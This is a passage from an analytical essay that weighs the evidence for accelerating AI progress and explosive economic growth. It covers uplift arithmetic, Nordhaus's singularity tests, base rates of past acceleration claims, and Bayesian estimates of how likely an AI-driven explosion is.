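METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve one of the later records. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, gains that would have cost roughly $3,300 and $2,300 in human labour. Much of what they tried was just adjusting settings slightly. This is a problem for the assumption that AI labour rises in proportion to A, because running twice as many agents adds little if they all find the same adjustments. Newer models may do better, and people working with agents may achieve more than either could alone.

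Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine such estimates into a single test and find that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra ECI point to raise research productivity by about 15%. On their figures, a 15% increase in research effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is enough to raise the next model's ECI by one point. If each point raises research productivity by more than that, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

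Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Even if AI's uplift rose from nothing to the fourfold figure that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, 16 compounding gains of 9% would account for the rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

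The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would already exceed it. A July note from METR (2026) calls the calibration a very loose first draft and says that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

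### Cotra's arithmetic

Cotra uses Anthropic's doubled pace to infer how much uplift its researchers must be getting from AI. The result, about tenfold, is far above most estimates, and each of the three steps in the inference depends on an assumption.

Cotra first argues that software progress must have more than doubled. Capability depends on both training compute and software, so if compute stays on its old trend, all the acceleration has to come from software. For overall progress to double in speed, software progress must be three times as fast if it normally accounts for half of the total, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

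The next step is to estimate how much extra labour the faster software progress implies. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that experiment compute has not grown faster than before. Under these assumptions, the labour increase is the square of the software speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. The table shows how much this estimate depends on what is assumed.

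| Assumption about experiment compute | Labour needed for 2× software progress | Labour needed for 3× |
|---|---|---|
| Expands in step with labour | 2× | 3× |
| Old trend, weight of 45% | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| Old trend, weight of 50% (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| Old trend, weight of two-thirds | 8× | 27× |

The first row corresponds to Tadepalli's objection that Anthropic probably expanded its experiments too. If it did, AI's direct uplift could be much smaller than Cotra infers.

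The last step raises the figure to about ten, because months of faster progress have made further improvements harder to find, by an amount that depends on β. Suppose that software efficiency, staff and experiment compute all used to triple each year. At twice the old pace, software improves ninefold a year, and research effort has to grow ninefold a year to sustain that. If experiment compute still only triples, labour must grow 27-fold. Hiring provides a factor of 3, so AI's uplift must grow ninefold a year, or threefold in six months. An uplift of 4 would have to reach 12 in that time.

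That is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate and to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff now informally report from internal models. The match is limited evidence, because METR's trial showed how unreliable such reports can be. From the eightfold rise in merged code, Kwa (2026) inferred only that coding help alone gives an uplift of more than 2. Kwa's simplest formula gives about 2.8, and under it a tenfold uplift would require a hundredfold rise in code. A tenfold uplift is therefore plausible only if AI now also helps a great deal with ideas, planning and interpretation.

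Todd did similar arithmetic in the other direction for Mythos Preview and got a much milder result, with a 1.6-fold labour uplift speeding up overall progress only about 1.2 times. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold uplift would less than double the pace of progress.

The arithmetic behind the tenfold estimate also counts against Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year. If staff reports are right that uplift rose from 4 in April to 12 in the autumn, that was just enough to keep software progress at twice its old pace, and uplift would have to grow even faster to raise the pace again. But if new ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than this example assumes, the same increase in uplift would raise the pace further.

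AECI scores could test the extrapolation within a year. They would rise by about 29 points at the current rate, or about 42 if the pace doubled steadily over the year. After six months the two paths would be only 3 points apart, too little to tell a compounding acceleration from an unusually good model.

### From AI companies to the whole economy

Faster AI research won't necessarily make the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could become far better at improving AI while most industries change at their usual pace.

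Money provides another feedback loop. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help train better models. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of these loops, so money could cause an acceleration that software alone could not. Their estimate of 9% per ECI point gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the threshold.

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points, so revenue has grown about 7% per point. If better models caused all of that growth, and spending on training compute grew in proportion, the money loop would add almost 0.5 and take the total just past 1. This calculation is optimistic because sales also grow as customers discover what existing models can do, and competition for scarce chips raises their price. The loop also can't outgrow the economy for long.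 Revenue of $100 billion that tripled every year would exceed American GDP in a little over five years.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed ways to detect whether explosive economic growth is approaching. His central question was whether information technology can replace other goods and inputs easily enough to dominate the economy.

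On the demand side, people would have to spend a growing share of their money on information products as these became cheaper. If the price of computing halves and people buy less than twice as much, computing's share of spending falls, and further progress in it matters less to the economy. On the supply side, computers and other capital would have to replace labour easily. Capital would then earn a growing share of income, and growth in productivity and wages would speed up. The table lists the main tests, and its last column applies them to the American data from earlier sections.

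| If a singularity were approaching | Nordhaus's result | Data to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information products would take a rising share of spending | Failed | Unclear; AI sales are growing fast from a small base |
| Productivity growth would accelerate | Failed | Faster than in the 2010s, but normal by postwar standards |
| Capital's share of income would rise | Passed | Still rising; labour's share is at a record low |
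| Capital would grow faster than output | Failed | Data centres add only slightly to the total stock |
| Information technology would make up more of the capital stock | Passed | Probably rising faster because of AI chips |
| Wage growth would accelerate | Failed | Hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation in the past year |

Even the two measures that passed were changing slowly, and Nordhaus calculated that a singularity would still be a century or more away. Newer data on income shares suggest a similar timescale. Labour's share of American business output has fallen from about 63% in 2000 to 52.7%, or 0.4 percentage points a year, and at that rate would take more than 120 years to reach zero. The fall could also have other causes, such as weaker competition between companies.

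Nordhaus tested the effects of older computers, which mostly helped people work. AI that could replace people entirely might change the trends he tested within a few years. So his tests are good evidence that no economic explosion has begun, but weaker evidence about whether more capable AI could start one.

### The argument over explosive growth

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent world average and enough to double output roughly every 2.6 years. Davidson concluded that economic theory and history give no good reason to rule out such growth this century. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and also found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but they thought high confidence was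 unwarranted.

The case for explosive growth starts with a limit on today's economy: people can't turn extra output directly into extra workers. A company can buy a second factory, but without more people to run it, the second adds less than the first. If AI and robots could do the work, companies could buy labour as well as machines, and doubling both would at least double output. Suppose a machine worker earns back its cost in one year, and its owners spend 30% of its earnings on more machine workers. The number of machine workers then grows by 30% a year. If some of them also do research, technology improves too, which restores the feedback loop between output and ideas that Kremer described and that falling birth rates broke.

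The main economic objection is that some tasks will be much harder to automate than others. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may be limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". If every task is essential, and AI did half of all work for free while people moved to the other half, output would only double. The earnings from each machine worker would also fall as their numbers grew, if land, energy or human approval remained scarce.

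Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu can reply that a bottleneck limits growth only while it stays the same size. In the example, automating 90% of work raises output tenfold and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. To produce 30% growth a year, AI would have to shrink the share of work that needs people by 23% a year. Sceptics can answer that even rapid automation has been much slower. When American farming was transformed after the Second World War, its output per hour grew by 5.7% a year. AI would have to raise output per hour about five times as fast across the whole economy, including in construction, care and government.

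A machine that can do any job could spread faster than the tractor did, because each type of farm machine could do only a few tasks. But physical work would also require robots, and companies would have to build the factories, mines and power stations needed to make and run them. Erdil and Besiroglu treat physical limits and regulation as important open questions. Regulation may matter before full automation is technically possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

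## How often past claims of acceleration held up

Growth models show how AI could cause an economic explosion, but economists built them to explain economies that have never had one. A forecaster also needs to know how far to trust claims that progress is speeding up. One starting point is the base rate, or how often similar claims turned out to be true.

### The record since 1904

Later events have settled the claims in the first eight rows of the table, and the other eight are still open. Three of the open claims concern an explosion. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this idea from Adams through Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, to Kurzweil, who expects a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if machines more intelligent than people arrived after 2030.

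| Claim | Quantity | Had its rate risen? | How long the rise lasted | Did the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1904 | Useful power from coal | Not shown; growth was steady | Old trend held for about ten more years | No |
| Adams, 1909 | None (phases of thought) | Not measurable | – | No |
| Von Foerster, 1960 | World population | Yes | Centuries, until 1963 | No |
| Triple Revolution committee, 1964 | American output per hour | Barely | A few years | No |
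| Toffler, 1970 | Speed from invention to use | Yes | Still continuing | Broadly yes |
| "New Economy" optimists, 1996–2000 | American output per hour | Yes | Nine years | No |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Computing per dollar | Yes | Until about 2015 | No |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute of the largest training runs | Yes | Still well above the old rate | No, growth was slower |
| Epoch AI, 2025–26 | ECI scores | Yes, roughly doubled | Two years so far | Open |
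| METR on Anthropic, 2026 | AECI scores | Probably, about doubled | One year so far | Open |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Pretraining loss | Yes, after a plateau | Nine months so far | Open |
| djbinder, 2026 | Famous mathematical problems solved | Yes | Six months so far | Open |
| Brynjolfsson, 2026 | American output per hour | Yes, compared with the 2010s | Since 2019 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Arrival of superhuman intelligence | No rate given | – | Open until 2030 |
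| Kurzweil's Singularity, 2005 | Human and machine intelligence | No single measure | – | Open until the mid-2040s |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output | Yes, over millennia | Until about 1973 | Open until 2047 |

### Three counts

Seven of the settled claims concern something measurable, and in five of them the rate really had risen. Only one of the seven forecasts came true, Toffler's prediction that inventions would keep reaching users faster. That is a poor record, since several of the forecasts would have come true if the current pace had simply continued. Two forecasts of an explosion or something like it have passed their dates, and both failed. Adams predicted that thought would reach its end in 1921, and von Foerster predicted that the population would become infinite.

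Laplace's rule turns such counts into rough probabilities:

probability = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The additions work like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The estimate starts at 50% when there are no cases, and a short run of failures can't reduce it to zero.

| | Record | Laplace estimate | If one failure were a success | If one success were a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
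| The rate had risen | 5 of 7 | 67% | 78% | 56% |
| The pace continued as forecast | 1 of 7 | 22% | 33% | 11% |
| An explosion followed | 0 of 2 | 25% | 50% | – |

At least two of these classifications are debatable. Adams guessed that coal power had grown more slowly in the eighteenth century, and he may have been right, which would make six real rises out of seven. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months did not last, but training compute has kept growing far faster than it did before 2012. Counting that as a success raises the rate of continued speed from 22% to 33%.

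The 25% for an explosion can't be right, because an explosion requires the rate to keep rising and so can't be more likely than a continued rise. The figure is high only because two cases are too few to move Laplace's rule far from its starting point of 50%. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps is more consistent. Of the five real rises, one continued as forecast, so the rule gives a 2/7 chance that a real rise continues. That one did not end in an explosion, so the rule gives a 1/3 chance that a continued rise does. The chance of an explosion when the reported rise is real is therefore about 10%. Reclassifying Toffler's forecast as a failure lowers this to 7%, and reclassifying OpenAI's as a success raises it to 11%. The result is stable, but much of it still comes from the imaginary cases that Laplace's rule adds to the real ones.

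Forecasts over a few years have a better record. Four of the five real rises lasted at least five years after the claim, which gives an estimate of 71%. The exception was population growth, which peaked three years after von Foerster's paper. The New Economy is a borderline case. Greenspan spotted the productivity revival eight years before it ended, but most forecasters revised their estimates only in 2000, about four years before it ended. Counting from 2000 lowers the estimate to 57%.

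All five recent measurements in the table also show some kind of rise. Adding them to the first count would bring it to 10 of 12. But statisticians may still revise the productivity figures, and the other four measurements largely reflect the same few AI models.

### Why the counts are fragile

The settled cases are famous, and how a claim turned out affects whether people remember it. Von Foerster's paper is well known partly because its prediction was so extreme. Modest claims make duller stories whether they prove right or wrong, so it is hard to say which way fame biases the count. A wider search would change the count. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000, and that it would design even better machines. Including his claim makes the record for explosions 0 of 3.

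The cases also overlap, because the productivity revival, Kurzweil's curve and OpenAI's count all depended on the same long improvement in computer chips. Counting them as one case leaves three real rises out of five (an estimated rate of 57%) and one successful forecast out of five (an estimated 29%). Both estimates move towards 50% because there is less independent evidence.

The count of explosions is also subject to a selection effect. People in a world that had already gone through an explosion would probably not be compiling lists of failed forecasts. If they never did, every such list would show zero explosions however common explosions were, and the two failures would carry no information. The effect is weaker for a purely economic explosion, since historians could live through 30% annual growth and write about it. But it is still a good reason not to treat the absence of past explosions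 as strong evidence.

### AI Impacts' search for discontinuities

Starting from technologies instead of famous claims gives a larger and more systematic sample. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, ranging from bridge spans to chess programs, for discontinuities, meaning sudden progress far beyond what the earlier trend implied. It measured each discontinuity in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five years, so it is a 95-year discontinuity.

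The researchers called a discontinuity large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if they judged it a clear departure from the earlier trend. They found a discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends (53%), and a large, robust one in 12 (32%). Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, produced all the large, robust discontinuities. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a discontinuity of ten years or more.

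These shares are too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities. They had collected about ninety suggestions, many from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8%, compared with 32% in AI Impacts' sample. Even in that sample, a trend had a large, robust discontinuity only about once in a thousand years on average.

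A discontinuity is a jump in level rather than an increase in the rate of progress. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts that at roughly 400 years of progress, but nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Land speed records, by contrast, accelerated without a comparable jump. Their rate of increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

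How far a jump appears to be ahead of trend also depends on the curve used. British warships had been growing along a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep following the hyperbola, so this is another case where the trend implied explosive growth that did not happen, although apparently nobody had forecast it.

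Jumps and changes of pace often occur together. Grace counted sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace concludes that a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The 38 trends contained 88 discontinuities, so as few as 14 (16%) may have come with a change of pace. A jump like the one at Claude Mythos Preview therefore makes a steeper trend a serious possibility, but doesn't establish one.

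The study found that 15 of 38 trends changed pace at some point in a history that could span centuries. It can't replace the count of claims because it didn't measure how often someone who announced a change was right.

### Whether AI belongs with earlier technologies

These base rates may mislead if AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that matters for growth. The usual argument that it does is that AI can do research, whereas electricity and cars could not. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debate what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do. Besiroglu gives a 65% chance that economic growth would then be at least ten times as fast for a decade or more, and Clancy gives 10% to 20%.

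Clancy points out that machines took over parts of intellectual work long ago. Books spread knowledge without a teacher, and mechanical calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, yet American output per person kept growing at about 2% a year. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) call tools that make research more efficient, such as the microscope, "inventions of methods of invention". They think generative AI is one, but that it will raise growth only if it contributes more than the fading effects of earlier information technology. Jones (2025) suggests that past inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest to do so.

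In a model Clancy describes, steady automation can leave growth unchanged. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the remaining tasks. If each of those tasks also takes 1% more hours every year because ideas are getting harder to find, the two effects cancel out. Growth speeds up only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

Besiroglu expects much faster automation. In the past, engineers had to design a machine for each task and reorganise the work around it, but a single AI system could take over many tasks at once. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that a typical new technology, even one as valuable as fusion power, is unlikely to cause explosive growth. They treat AI as an exception because it could let companies increase the supply of labour by investing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI's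 total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, while the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

People can also disagree about how much history to include. Davidson contrasts 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries with 10,000 years in which world growth sped up. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If a third had been shorter by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. The long history shows that growth can rise tenfold, but it is a poor guide to when the next such rise will happen.

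Baily and colleagues list 16 general-purpose technologies, from farming to the internet, which can be used to estimate a rough base rate. Farming and the early industrial age, with its factories and steam engines, each came before a lasting increase in the growth rate of tenfold or more. Counting factories and steam engines as one case gives 2 successes in 15, so Laplace's rule puts the chance for the next such technology at 18%. None of the eight technologies from the railway onwards counts as a success, and using only those lowers the estimate to 10%. Clancy's estimate of 10% to 20% is therefore close to what someone would reach by treating AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology.

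To get from there to Besiroglu's 65%, the special features of AI would have to multiply the odds of explosive growth by about 9 to 17. That seems too much for an argument that rests mostly on models of conditions nobody has observed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that growth economists also disagree about how far hard-to-automate tasks would hold growth back. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

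Still, no earlier technology could have replaced researchers altogether, so some increase in the probability is reasonable. Multiplying the odds by three to five gives a probability of roughly 25% to 50%. The top of that range matches Erdil and Besiroglu's "about as likely as not". The multiplier is a judgment, and all these probabilities assume AI that can do nearly all human work.

AI does not yet meet that condition. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028. According to O'Reilly, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who calls AI a "normal technology", doubts that even recursive self-improvement would break the historical pattern. While people still have to do essential parts of the research, the record of earlier technologies deserves most of its usual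 weight. Even if AI completely replaced researchers in the future, that would not show that progress has already sped up.

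## Signs that separate real acceleration from apparent acceleration

A base rate assigns every claim the same probability, although some past claims rested on much better evidence than others. The same cases suggest eight signs that a forecaster can check for in a new claim. Each sign would have helped people judge some of the past claims but misled them about others.

### How the rise was measured

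A claim deserves more trust if someone chose the measure before the data came in. The automation commission could check the 1964 productivity claim because government statisticians had been publishing output per hour for years. Adams's phases of history had no measure, so nobody could check them.

The surge in solved mathematical problems does well on this test. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* took conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated the list in 2020 and found that they stayed open with a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 0.35 problems from a list of 100 in six months. The count for 2026 was 32. AI Impacts warns of various biases in its figure, but they would have to skew it by a factor of about 90 to explain the difference.

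Fixing a target in advance helps less if the target is vague. OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it reported that month that it had succeeded. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks without help, so OpenAI could have missed its target under a stricter definition.

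A measure chosen in advance can also be a bad one. The first official productivity figures for 1996 hid a real acceleration.

Agreement between several measures is reassuring only if they can go wrong separately. If each pair of measures has a correlation of r, then n of them carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three measures with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair provide only as much evidence as about 1.15 independent measures, so the second and third add very little. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures probably overlap heavily, and so do Kurzweil's fifteen lists of milestones.

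Disagreement between measures is often more informative than agreement. Pay has not risen with American productivity since 2025, and OpenAI's capability scores did not start rising faster when its pretraining loss broke from its trend. Even a single set of tests can give conflicting results. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon at 80% success rose quickly for a while but seemed to return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3.

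Measures of activity have misled people more often than measures of results. Computers filled American offices for years before productivity picked up. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) treated the time OpenAI's agents spent running as work done. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as its counts of code and experiments.

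Still, a forecaster who ignored inputs would have missed the sharp rise in training compute after 2012, which came before most of the gains in AI capability. Counts of results can also mislead, because steadily improving models can produce a sudden surge in solved problems.

People's reports about their own productivity are even less reliable. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff arrived at their twelvefold uplift by voting with emoji in informal Slack polls (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises basic questions about the earlier fourfold figure, such as what Anthropic asked and how long people spent answering.

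When people avoid a measurement, their avoidance can be more informative than the measured results. In METR's second trial, many developers refused to work without AI, which was a better sign of its value than the timings. Interviews can also reveal how a speed-up works. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas.

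### Whether the number holds up

The next few releases are usually the best way to tell a steeper trend from a one-time jump. Waiting would have corrected OpenAI's estimate that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, because no system used more compute than AlphaGo Zero for about three years. Releases since the 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have continued the steeper trend.

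One more model also fits Anthropic's faster trend, although a single model can't rule out a slower one. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, points out that Kaplan's December post mentions an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. A reader replied that Anthropic's pace between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would lead to a score of about 185 by mid-November, which is close to the internal model's score.

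If a rise holds up across several releases, it was real, but its persistence so far gives little idea of how long it will last. Forecasters were most optimistic about the American productivity revival just as it ended.

Anyone with the data can also remove a point or a group and refit the line. Leaving out farming substantially reduced the postwar rise in American productivity growth, and leaving out GPT-4 substantially reduces the ECI's change of slope.

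For Anthropic's AECI scores, the estimated speed-up depends more on the choice of method than on chance. The alternative analyses, which give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, assume different distributions of task difficulty, and Brinsa notes that most fit the data about equally well. A forecaster should therefore use the range from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of METR's narrower confidence interval.

The finding that the trend steepened is more robust than the estimate of how much. When dprkay modeled a jump at Mythos, with the steeper slope starting ten weeks later, the new slope was still 1.69 times the old one. Excluding the Mythos models makes the recent trend even steeper, at 34.8 points a year. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are catching up because Anthropic can now train them on Mythos's outputs, in which case that trend will soon flatten.

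Dropping groups can also mislead, as it did when Robert Gordon excluded computer manufacturing from his analysis in 1999. A real break first appears as an outlier, so a forecaster who discards every outlier will miss it at that stage.

### Causes and limits

A cause has to come before its effect by roughly the time it needs to work. American productivity growth picked up almost three years before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI can't have started that rise. The timing fits much better for reasoning models and the 2024 acceleration in capability scores, though one analysis dates that acceleration to five months before the models' release.

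The timing at Anthropic fits poorly with the idea that AI's help began the acceleration. The scores began to rise faster in October 2025, before Opus 4.5 was available to the public, and dprkay expects a long delay before a better model affects research, because training takes time and researchers have to learn how to use the model. METR also thinks other causes probably mattered more at first. Hiring may be one, since two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it and one called it the biggest factor.

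Companies had been buying computers for more than a decade before productivity growth revived in 1995, so a test that required the effect to follow immediately would have wrongly ruled computers out as a cause. But if any delay is acceptable, almost any cause will fit. Before looking at the data, it helps to state how long a delay to expect.

The last sign is whether the inputs behind a rise can keep growing. With simple arithmetic, forecasters could have seen that von Foerster's formula would eventually require more births than were possible and that OpenAI's compute trend would eventually cost more than anyone could spend.

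Growth in the use of AI agents has a similar limit. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that heavy users among the company's researchers doubled their daily token use between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 worth each. Another year at that pace would bring that to about $8 million per researcher per day. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the listed price, growth will have to slow soon.

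Such limits give only the latest date by which acceleration must end. Population growth peaked in 1963, more than forty years before the limit on births would have mattered. Forecasts based on a limit can also be too pessimistic if people find a substitute, as engineers did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic in the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

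### How much data a doubled slope needs

Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now seems to rise by 30. Seven models come out at monthly intervals over six months, and their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation, σ, of 3 points. The standard error of the new slope, which is its typical error from chance, is

σ / √Σ(t − mean t)²

The seven dates are −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 months from the middle release. Their squares add up to 28, or 28/144 = 0.194 when time is in years. The square root of 0.194 is 0.44, and 3 divided by 0.44 gives a standard error of about 6.8 points a year.

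The change of 15 points is 2.2 times its standard error, just past the usual threshold of two. But the estimate would vary by chance, so a forecaster who required that threshold would miss a true doubling about four times in ten.

Two complications weaken the result. First, the earlier slope is also an estimate, with a standard error of 2.2 if it comes from eight models spread evenly over 18 months with the same scatter. Second, the errors may be correlated, because models released close together often share a pretrained base or do well on the same benchmarks. The table uses a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of neighbouring new releases, which halves with each further step. It shows the standard error of the change in slope, followed by the number of standard errors in a 15-point change.

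| | Six months, 7 releases | Twelve months, 13 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier slope known exactly, independent errors | 6.8 (2.2) | 2.7 (5.6) |
| Earlier slope estimated | 7.1 (2.1) | 3.4 (4.4) |
| Earlier slope estimated, correlated errors | 8.7 (1.7) | 4.5 (3.4) |

A real doubling may therefore fall short of the threshold after six months, but it should be clear after a year, even with correlated errors. The extra six months help so much because they add releases and spread them over a longer period.

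More data can't correct a bias that grows over time. If a company tunes each new model more closely to the benchmarks and this adds 5 points a year to its scores, the measured slope will be 5 points a year too high however many models it releases. An unusually slow earlier period also exaggerates acceleration, and Brinsa raises the possibility that Anthropic had one before late 2025. If the normal slope was 20 points a year rather than 15, the increase is only 10 points a year, or 1.1 standard errors after six months with correlated errors.

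Choosing the break date after seeing the scores also makes false alarms more likely. Testing ten dates, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, would give about a 22% chance of at least one if the tests were independent. The tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 2.5%.

### The claims of 2026

The table applies the eight signs to the main claims of faster progress. "Withheld" means a company has the relevant data but has not published enough for outsiders to judge.

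| | ECI since 2024 | Anthropic's AECI | OpenAI's loss | Famous problems solved | American productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure fixed before the claim | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Independent measures agree | Partly | Withheld | No | Partly | No |
| Results rather than activity | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Measured, and outsiders can check | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
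| Rise survived later data | Yes | So far | Too early | Too early | Yes |
| Holds after dropping points or groups | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Timing fits the proposed cause | Mostly | Withheld | Withheld | Yes | No |
| Inputs can keep growing | For a few years | Withheld | Withheld | No | Unclear |

The ECI's acceleration has the best support. Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but the evidence that AI is the cause is poor. The mathematical surge is marked "no" for inputs because the list of famous problems will run out.

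OpenAI's loss curve gets "partly" for results because predicting text well is only a step towards doing useful work. Its timing is hard to judge without knowing how much training compute each model used.

Anthropic's missing entries mostly concern what caused the speed-up and whether it can continue. "Withheld" should not count as "no", because private evidence can be stronger than public evidence. Brinsa writes that Anthropic, in the private version of its August risk report, put its central estimate of AI's speed-up just below 2 but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

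Adding up the signs to get a total score would be a mistake, because some of them overlap and failing a single one can be enough to reject a claim, as when the supposed cause came after its effect.

### Combining a base rate with the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the record of past claims with evidence about a new one. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

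new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. In the detection example, the observed change in slope is exactly 15. With s for the standard error, the ratio for "the slope doubled" against "nothing changed" is

exp(15² / 2s²)

If s is 6.8, the evidence multiplies the odds by about 11. If the earlier slope is estimated and the errors are correlated, s is 8.7 and the evidence multiplies the odds by about 4.

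Reported rises were real in about 67% of the settled cases, so the starting odds that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has really sped up are about 2 to 1. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the odds rise to about 6 to 1, or 86%.

The formula alone could justify a higher ratio for a year of AECI scores, but it ignores the choice of method, which can bring the estimated speed-up down to 1.1. There is also a risk of counting the same evidence twice, because most people who made the earlier claims had a chart or a statistic too, so the 67% already allows for an ordinary amount of supporting data. Only evidence better than theirs, such as METR's access to internal records, should raise the 67% much.

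The table shows how the answer changes with other illustrative values. The base rates of 56% and 78% come from reclassifying one past case.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 66% | 79% | 93% |
| 67% | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| 78% | 84% | 91% | 97% |

A real rise is more likely than not in every cell, but how long it will last is much less certain. Real rises lasted at least five more years in 57% to 71% of past cases, depending on how we count the New Economy. Multiplying that range by the 86% probability that Anthropic's rise is real gives a probability of about 50% to 60% that it is real and lasts at least five more years. That estimate may be too high, because population and productivity change far more slowly than AI.

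Based on the record of past claims, a real acceleration has about a 10% chance of becoming an explosion, in which the pace keeps rising until some limit stops it. If AI's potential to do its own research multiplies the odds by three, the chance of an explosion in AI progress is 25%. Including the possibility that the acceleration isn't real lowers this to about 21%. The same calculation gives about 9% with no multiplier and about 31% with a multiplier of five.

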